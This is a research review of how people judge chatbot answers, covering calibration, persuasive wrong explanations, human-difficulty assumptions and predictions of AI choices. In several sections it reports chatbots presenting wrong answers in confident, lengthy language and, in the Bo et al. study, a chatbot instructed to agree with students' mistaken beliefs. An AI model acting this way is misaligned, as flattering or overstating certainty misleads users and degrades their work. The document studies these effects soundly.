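In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from the text alone. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 each answer 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional level. A small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions.

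The researchers measured what they called the model's confidence in each answer. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They then had the model explain its answer. People who saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 American adults each judged 40 answers, with explanations in the models' default style.

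To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues grouped the answers by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. The calibration gap is the difference between this average for people and for the model. The discrimination gap is the difference between their scores on the measure used earlier for Anna and Ben, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

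| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

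People who read the default explanations scored 0.59, which means they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If 30 of 100 answers were wrong and a user had time to check 30, checking at random would catch 9 errors on average. Assuming confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, a user who scored 0.59 would catch about 11 by checking the answers they trusted least. A user who could see the model's own confidence, which scored 0.75, would catch about 16. The models' internal numbers therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached readers.

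People also overestimated the models' accuracy, particularly on the multiple-choice questions, but this result is less certain. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that low and high model confidence would be about equally common, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. A participant who expected 85% would have been too optimistic in the experiment but right about the larger sample. The discrimination score doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on average confidence.

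Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. After judging each of the model's answers, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging the answers, though they may not have been experts.

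### Longer and more confident answers

In the second experiment, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and length of the models' explanations to see which features people relied on. They had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

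People saw the same answers with explanations of three different lengths, and the longer the explanation, the more they trusted the answer. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest. Because the answers were the same at every length, ignorance of the subject cannot explain the difference in trust. People seem to have taken a longer explanation as a sign that the answer was true. This may work reasonably well with other people, since someone who can explain an answer at length often knows the subject, but a language model can explain a wrong answer at length just as easily as a right one.

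Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' explanations sound more certain than their internal numbers warrant. One is that companies train chatbots on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The researchers did not test either idea.

People were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a chatbot's wording always matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which it happened to match. In those ratings, the discrimination gap was between a third and two-thirds smaller, depending on the model. In the example with 30 errors, the user would now catch 13 or 14.

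These estimates are somewhat high because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the discrimination score for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still above the 0.59 for default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less sure, gave similar results.

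However, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Participants could better tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but they had nothing to replace those answers with. Outside the experiment, users can look up answers they doubt, so matched wording might be more useful in practice than this result suggests.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation when it came with high confidence, even if the recommendation was wrong. When the system expressed low confidence in good advice, that led people to reject it. People also considered the system more useful when its confidence was high, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their products from expressing doubt.

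### Errors that look like good answers

Earlier research had found that a convincing explanation could leave people worse off than no help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw explanations from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a third saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim instead, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

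| | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |

On average, the explanations seemed as good as the Wikipedia paragraphs, and people who read them took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently did not notice anything suspicious. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who copied them would have done slightly better than those who read the explanations and decided for themselves.

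Participants often said they trusted an explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages it drew on, or because they knew nothing about the topic. Some missed errors for one of these reasons, and many probably for both.

People miss some chatbot errors even on easy questions, so ignorance is not the only problem. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reorganizing information. They rated the questions by how hard people expected them to be, and had other participants judge whether the models' answers were right. For the larger models trained to follow instructions, they found no level of difficulty low enough that either the models made no errors or people could spot the ones they made. They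 give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92". Anyone who misses that error could have found it by doing the sum, so the likelier causes are trust in the answer's appearance or a failure to check.

Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided a question or produced text that did not answer it, which made the failure obvious. Larger models trained with human feedback gave more right answers, but they also gave many more plausible wrong answers to questions that early models would have avoided.

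Some later models, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini and GPT-6 Astra, have partly reversed this change by admitting gaps in their knowledge more often than some older models. These admissions give users some of the information that readers in the Steyvers experiment lacked. The remaining errors can still be hard to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported in May that chatbots might be making fewer things up but still gave wrong answers in polished, very confident language.

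The limits of a more accurate model can be harder for users to learn. In the earlier example, a chatbot is wrong 30% of the time and a user notices a third of the errors, or about one in every ten answers. If the error rate falls to 5% and the user still notices a third of the errors, that becomes one in every sixty answers. Most users would prefer the more accurate model, but they will have less evidence about where the remaining errors are. According to Axios, people may also stop checking facts once AI is right often enough, in which case they would notice an even smaller share of the errors.

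### When a chatbot agrees with the user's mistake

Chatbots can also mislead people by confirming what they already believe. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested how such agreement affects novices. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two programs that each trained a prediction model and contained four planted errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each model with a chatbot's help. The study used two chatbots, both running on GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed one to support the student's beliefs even when they were wrong, while the other usually corrected wrong beliefs. On questions that contained no mistaken belief, the two chatbots were about equally accurate.

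Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. The students asked both chatbots for help with similar misconceptions and relied on them about equally often, but they spent much more of their time following bad advice with the agreeable one.

The students could check the model's accuracy and other scores in the program, and they reported less improvement with the agreeable chatbot. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and only seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreeableness. Several blamed themselves, including one who thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student's questions had not been open-ended enough. Users can learn a chatbot's limits only if they notice a poor result and recognize that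 the chatbot contributed to it.

Users can also mistake a right answer for a wrong one. Another student was sure that the model was not overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training data at the expense of general patterns. The corrective chatbot correctly said that the model was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. A user like this will underestimate the chatbot on the questions where it could have helped.

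Agreeable answers did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, but these students were no more likely to notice that the chatbot was agreeing with them. The experiment shows how much a sycophantic chatbot can harm a novice's work, but not how often commercial chatbots behave this way. Bo and colleagues deliberately made one chatbot agreeable and encouraged the students to state their beliefs, which gave it something to agree with. They tested the effect of agreement with mistaken beliefs, not compliments.

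### Overrating work done with a chatbot

Users who miss a chatbot's errors will also overrate the work they produce with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes the results: participants scored about three points higher than a comparison group drawn from existing test norms, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Because the chatbot did help them, they may have found it harder to notice how often it failed.

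People who do badly on a test usually overrate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, this pattern weakened or disappeared among people who used AI. This may be because strong and weak test-takers who accept the chatbot's answers will get similar scores and have similar grounds for confidence.

In research described in a WBUR opinion piece (2026), participants with higher AI literacy were more confident in their performance but less accurate in assessing it. This is a correlation, so it does not show that teaching people about AI worsens their judgement. People who score highly on AI literacy may simply be enthusiasts who trust the tools more. The finding does suggest that general knowledge of AI is a poor substitute for checking a particular answer.

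Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a chatbot that lowered people's scores, unlike the one in Fernandes and colleagues' study, which raised them. Qi and Wang cite this experiment as evidence that people overrate AI. Across five studies with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always say they didn't know.

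In the second study, 812 people answered the questions with or without the option of asking the AI. Half could win 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer.

| | Right answers | Declined to answer | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 17% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 10% | 1% | 76 |
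| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 21% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 17% | 2% | 74 |

Without AI or money, people had a good sense of how little they knew about these details, with an average confidence of 30 and a success rate of 28%. Access to the AI lowered the success rate to 10% and raised average confidence to 76.

Ignorance cannot explain this drop, because both groups were equally ignorant to begin with. Some people with access to the AI must have missed right answers they would otherwise have found or guessed. People who don't know an answer can also safely decline to give one. When no money was at stake, people without AI declined on 17% to 44% of questions across the five studies, while people with AI declined on only 1% to 6%. The same thing happened in a study where the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results.

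The experiment shows that people may not notice when a chatbot has gone beyond its limits. It doesn't measure how often AI advice makes people less accurate in everyday life, because Marcoccia and colleagues designed the questions to make the AI fail. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Following advice from a usually reliable source is sensible, and participants may have had good experiences with chatbots before.

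### Whether people do better when they can check and have more to lose

Someone could object that these experiments make users look worse at judging answers than they are. Participants in the trivia experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were not allowed to look anything up, and most people in such studies lose nothing by being wrong. At home, a person with a worrying symptom or a large tax bill can check the answer on another website and has good reason to.

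Looking things up helps. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read Wikipedia paragraphs were right on 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 35% for those who read its explanations. But they took two and a half times as long, and saving time is a main reason for using a chatbot. People who saw both the explanation and the paragraphs relied less on wrong explanations than those who saw only the explanation, but they were no more accurate than people who saw only the paragraphs. The same was true of people who saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides.

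People who are able to check an answer also may not do so. Aalto University's announcement of the research by Fernandes and colleagues, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, warned that users lose more than they realize by stopping after a single prompt. A follow-up question takes little effort, but it is a weaker check than an independent source because the chatbot may repeat its error or give in to the user's doubts. Some students in the study by Bo and colleagues said that asking chatbots "are you sure?" had little effect.

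Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of stakes in their third study, with 843 people. They reminded participants of the payments at every question. People with money at stake asked the AI for help on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3. Their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%. The objection is therefore partly right, because people relied less on bad advice when errors cost them money. But paid participants without AI still did much better, answering 27% of questions correctly and declining 41%. Under the payment rules, these averages amount to a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions for people with AI and about 3 cents for people without it.

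The sums were small, although a loss of 36 cents was almost as much as the 30 pence that participants earned for taking part. The study does not show what people would do with a thousand dollars or their health at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked for the answers elsewhere, so they could not tell whether the money led people to check more or just to trust the AI less.

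Evidence is mixed on whether people are more careful with AI when the stakes are high. Qi and Wang describe the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court penalized a lawyer for submitting citations that an AI system had invented. The stakes were high and a lawyer is well equipped to look up a case, so neither ignorance nor lack of access explains the failure to check. One case does not show how common such failures are. Qi and Wang also cite research by Filiz and colleagues in which 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions but only 51% did so for more serious ones. Higher stakes may therefore make people more cautious about AI in general. This caution protects them from some errors, but it also leads them to reject good advice unless they can tell which answers to distrust.

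Everyday tasks also differ in how readily they expose an error. Users find out without checking when a program crashes or a recipe fails, but a wrong date in a history summary may never cause a visible problem. Qi and Wang, crediting De Véricourt and Gurkan, add that people often find out whether advice was right only when they follow it. Even people who keep using a chatbot can therefore miss evidence in its favour, much like those who give up on it. Users who check only the answers that look doubtful will find some errors but count the convincing ones as successes.

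## How people extend what they saw to tasks they did not try

A user who correctly judges every answer still knows only how the chatbot did on the questions they asked. They have to extrapolate to other questions, which will make up most of its later work. Extrapolating often works with people. For example, an accountant who can prepare a company's tax return can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. A chatbot's strengths and weaknesses may not be related in the same way, and several experiments have tested how well people account for this.

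### What one answer changes

Vafa and colleagues measured the human generalization function with an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and estimated the same likelihood again. The difference between the two estimates is the change in belief. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions without learning which model had answered. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles and similar tasks designed to be difficult for language models.

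For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 examples. On a test set of 492 pairs, BERT scored 0.81 at distinguishing pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not, on the same scale as Anna's and Ben's discrimination scores. A predictor given only whether the model's earlier answer was right scored 0.60. People's inferences therefore follow regular patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

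BERT's predictions for 10,000 random pairs suggest that people change their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. The average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT learned from data that contained an unusually high number of belief changes, but the survey responses showed the same difference. Reacting more to wrong answers need not be a mistake. If a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 65% of the time), a right answer raises the probability that it is good from 50% to 59%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 12.5%.

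Whether people changed their beliefs also depended on the subject and apparent difficulty of the questions. BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change beliefs about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change beliefs about arithmetic. A wrong answer to a simple question about colours had a larger predicted effect on beliefs about advanced chemistry than a right answer, which had little. One participant explained a change of belief by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

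These habits seem to work better for predicting people than for predicting language models. In a smaller experiment with chemistry and logic questions, participants saw answers from people and AI systems without knowing which were which, so they presumably reasoned the same way about both. The more confident they were that a person would answer another question correctly, the more often that person did. This relationship was less clear for language models. The experiment covered only two topics and used answers from only 15 people, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

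### What a wrong inference costs

A numerical example with the two mathematical models described earlier illustrates how much harm a wrong inference can do. Suppose a user has 40 problems in arithmetic, 30 in single-variable calculus and 30 in multivariable calculus. The narrow model can solve only the arithmetic problems, and the broad one can solve all but the single-variable calculus problems.

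A user of the narrow model gives it the 40 arithmetic problems and gets 40 right answers. A user of the broad model gives it all 100 problems and gets 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts *a* points, the narrow model scores 40 and the broad model scores 70 − 30*a*. The two are equally useful when *a* is 1. When *a* is 9, the broad model scores −200, although it would score 70 for a user who knew about the gap.

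The value of *a* also determines how confident a user should be before relying on the model. A user who believes that an answer has probability *b* of being right can expect to gain *b* − *a*(1 − *b*) points by using it. This gain is positive when *b* is above *a*/(1 + *a*), which Vafa and colleagues call the deployment threshold. The threshold is 50% when *a* is 1, 90% when *a* is 9 and 99% when *a* is 99.

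They score each belief with the formula *yb* + *a*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The score is the user's confidence, *b*, if the model is right, and the user's doubt, 1 − *b*, multiplied by *a* if it is wrong. They then divide the total score by the highest possible total, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose users in the example are 95% confident about every problem they give to a model and 5% confident about the rest. The narrow model then scores 0.95 at every threshold, because its users are right about all three kinds of problem. The broad model's score falls from 0.68 at a threshold of 50% to 0.24 at 90% and 0.07 at 99%, because higher thresholds give more weight to its users' misplaced confidence about single-variable calculus.

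Vafa and colleagues scored eight real models in this way, three of which are shown here.

| Deployment threshold | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which makes them a worse choice when errors have serious consequences.

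The survey contains real cases of such false confidence. Participants who saw Meta's Llama-2 (70B) solve an economics problem about saving and spending became more confident that it would get a line of arithmetic right, but it got it wrong. The model also worked out which position one football player held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem about her teammate.

### How strong the evidence about GPT-4 is

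The reversal in GPT-4's ranking is much weaker evidence than these cases, partly because Vafa and colleagues calculated the scores using beliefs simulated with BERT rather than people's actual beliefs about GPT-4. If BERT predicted that an answer would not change a person's belief, they kept the original estimate. Otherwise they adjusted it using the average belief that survey participants held after seeing a right or a wrong answer. The simulated person had also seen only one answer, while real users see many. The researchers say that beliefs after several answers need further data, and that people's inferences may change as they get to know the technology.

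The differences at 99% are also very small, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392. At this threshold, wrong answers count for so much that the score nearly equals the average doubt about questions the model got wrong. The simulated users therefore gave the model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of answering these questions correctly, whether it was GPT-4 or the much weaker Alpaca. Each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and a good model gets relatively few of them wrong, so chance could account for a difference of one or two hundredths.

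Most of GPT-4's fall would occur even if its users had no special false confidence. At a threshold of 50%, a user who gives every question a 60% chance, whatever the model, would score 0.57 with a model that is right 85% of the time and 0.47 with one that is right 35% of the time. These are close to the actual scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca. At 99%, the scores would be 0.41 and 0.40. The better model's lead almost disappears because the score now depends almost entirely on the model's errors. The drop from 0.57 to 0.41 accounts for all but about 0.03 of GPT-4's total fall of 0.19. With a different scoring rule, Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models at 95% and became the worst only at 99%.

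It is safer to conclude that seeing one answer did very little to help the simulated users predict where any of the models would fail. This may not be their fault, since an answer about Hume's moral philosophy is poor evidence of how a model will handle questions about metabolism. The models are also old, and the ranking of GPT-4 against Alpaca is weak evidence about the systems people use now.

### Expecting an AI's strengths to go together

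People who receive more feedback do generalize from one subject to another, sometimes too readily. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 American online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system, and could earn a bonus for accurate estimates of the other's score. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores.

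Participants who received no feedback expected the AI system to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more right. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate as the people. Participants who received feedback adjusted their expectations quickly during the first four to six sets, but not completely. After 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 higher.

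Participants also expected an AI system's scores in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's. When a weak AI system did badly in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, even though they had been underestimating its scores in mathematics and video games. They learned that it was better at some subjects than others, but their estimates for the four subjects remained too close together.

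The trivia results appear to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers left beliefs about other questions unchanged. But the trivia players saw whole sets of results. A person can reasonably ignore one wrong answer yet lower their expectations after a score of three out of twelve, which is much better evidence about an AI system.

The result also depends on how Kelly and colleagues built their AI systems. They chose a language model separately for each subject to match the people's scores, so one "AI system" could combine the answers of several models. Participants who expected a single intelligence behind all four scores were wrong about this experiment, but might have been closer to right about a real chatbot. Still, participants saw the scores for each subject four times and were paid to be accurate, so they had the evidence and a reason to revise their estimates.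 The language models dated from the time of GPT-3, and most people had little experience of chatbots in January 2023.

More recent evidence on high expectations of AI concerns time rather than accuracy. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that people expected AI help to shorten a task by 68.5 seconds on average. Their predictions did not match the times of people who did the tasks with AI, in any of the four kinds of task or at either level of difficulty. The study did not test how people would revise a prediction after seeing a model succeed or fail.

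### The human-difficulty assumption

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people assume tasks that are hard for people are also hard for a chatbot. They call this "human projection".

One theory is that people judge a person or a machine by one overall ability and rank tasks on one scale of difficulty. Failure on an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability. Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students solve 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 20%. The probability that the student is strong drops from 50% to 9% if they fail an easy problem, but only to 27% if they fail a hard one. It rises to 78% if they solve a hard problem, but only to 55% if they solve an easy one.

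People expect a student to fail harder problems more often, and they are usually right, but the same reasoning misleads them about a machine whose failures are unrelated to human difficulty. In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

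In one experiment, 911 paid participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on problems, and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. When people's actual success rate on a problem was 10 percentage points lower, predicted success was 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants therefore knew that ChatGPT differed from a person, but not by how much. After seeing ChatGPT's result on another problem, they lowered their estimates more if it had failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more if it had solved a hard problem than an easy one.

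#### Whether feedback corrects the assumption

The human-difficulty assumption can also affect decisions about when to use AI. If an AI system beats people at hard tasks, someone who makes this assumption will conclude that it is better at easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People answered 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each set correctly. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems.

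Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, 30 for each set of problems, and after each choice saw whether it had succeeded. They then chose who would do ten more problems from each set. Some participants saw an AI with a name, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw a "black box" described without human references.

| | Humanlike AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
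| Gave only the hard problems to the AI (best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Gave both sets to the AI | 34% | 15% |

Most people in both groups made the best choice, so feedback can overcome the assumption, or at least keep it from doing harm. But the humanlike presentation more than doubled the share of people who relied on the AI for everything. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that this presentation encouraged participants to judge the AI as they would a person.

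Some participants may have given both sets to the AI because of bad luck. The AI was only 12 percentage points worse than people on the easy problems, so someone who tried the AI and people 15 times each would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time. The error also made only a small difference to the score. Giving both sets to the AI averages 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best policy. But chance affected both groups, so it is a less likely explanation for the difference between them. The groups had only 59 and 58 members, and the experiment does not show which part of the humanlike presentation mattered.

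#### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

People can apply the same reasoning to the kind of mistake a chatbot makes. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested how people react to chatbot mistakes using Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. From real conversations, they took pairs of wrong answers to the same question, asked in different words. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 451 current or expecting parents the reasonable mistakes and 454 the unreasonable ones.

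The unreasonable mistakes reduced participants' belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) went on to use it, so the evidence about use is much weaker than the evidence about beliefs.

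Both groups judged the same chatbot, and parents found most of its answers highly useful, so at least one group drew the wrong conclusion about it. Their reasoning could still have been reasonable, because poor chatbots might make strange mistakes more often than good ones, and the participants had seen no successes that could have reassured them.

### When errors on easy tasks matter less

If people make the human-difficulty assumption, errors on easy tasks should put them off a tool more than errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues expected this in their experiment on AI-generated diagrams, but the amount people were willing to pay barely depended on whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks.

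The 577 participants, all American adults, saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a branch or similar complication. Each group saw the tool make one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then saw new diagrams, wrote their own prompts and bid for the chance to use the tool. If it drew the diagram correctly, they would receive 50 cents.

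A computer drew a random price for each try. Participants who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid the drawn price rather than their bid. This rule gives people a reason to bid exactly what they think a try is worth. If someone indifferent to risk bids 25 cents, that implies they believe the try has a 50% chance of success.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the success rate shown |
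|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell as people saw more errors, but by much less than the value of a try fell. People who saw only one error bid well below 45 cents. They may have disliked the gamble, or doubted their own prompts because the successes they had seen came from someone else's prompts, so the low bids do not prove that they underestimated the tool.

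People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw errors on hard diagrams bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so a small effect remains possible.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions depend on whether a tool's limits match their expectations and on how clearly they can see those limits. A calculator multiplies better than any person but cannot hold a conversation, and people still rely on it because they know what it can do. An AI tool that fails on simple diagrams but succeeds on complex ones may surprise users, but those who recognize the pattern can still work with it. In this experiment the pattern was easy to see because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity and all the errors were at one end. A chatbot whose errors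 depended on an unusual character in the request would be much harder to understand. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the researchers propose testing such cases next.

#### Whether the two results conflict

The diagram result limits the conclusions of Dreyfuss and Raux but does not contradict them, because the experiments measured different things. In the mathematics experiment, people stated their beliefs after seeing one result, whereas in the diagram experiment they decided how much to pay after seeing ten results and a summary. Anthis and colleagues also asked people how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on easy diagrams did lower those expectations significantly more than errors on hard ones. The effect was small but in the direction the human-difficulty assumption predicts.

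Similar average bids also do not show that people ignored the pattern in the tool's failures. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and these changes could cancel out across a mixture of diagrams.

The effect may also be limited to some users. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. People who followed the subject more closely did not show this difference, perhaps because they had already heard that AI systems can fail at simple things. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis after their main prediction had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

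The experiments suggest that people start by assuming that tasks hard for humans are also hard for chatbots, but can partly set this assumption aside when they see a clear pattern of results. Chatbot users seldom see one, because nobody arranges their requests by difficulty or marks the errors. The assumption does the most harm on tasks where human difficulty is the worst guide to chatbot performance. The mathematics experiment used a much older model, but GPT-6 Astra's better results in pictured mathematics than in counting suggest that such tasks still exist.

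### Expecting a chatbot to choose as the user would

Many requests have no right answer because they depend on the user's preferences, such as how much to give to charity or how much risk to take with savings. A user who delegates such a decision has to predict what the chatbot will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested these predictions in January 2025 with 300 Americans. Participants first made nine choices about money, such as how much to bet and how much to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they were close. They saw the instructions the chatbot had received, but did not know that it was GPT-4o.

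| | Average human choice | Average prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. On all nine problems, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On eight of them, it was only 8% to 20% of the way from the human average to GPT-4o's choice. On the ninth, the bet shown in the table, it was even further from GPT-4o's choice than the human average was.

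Participants also expected the chatbot to share their preferences. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 tokens more than other participants predicted. The same pattern appeared on all nine problems. Participants' generosity also predicted their estimates for a new giving problem that they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers.

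People make a similar mistake about each other. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices. On average, people's own choices influenced these predictions slightly more than they had influenced predictions about AI. But the average predictions were much more accurate, probably because most people's preferences are a better guide to other people than to GPT-4o. Using one's own preferences is still a reasonable starting point when one knows little else.

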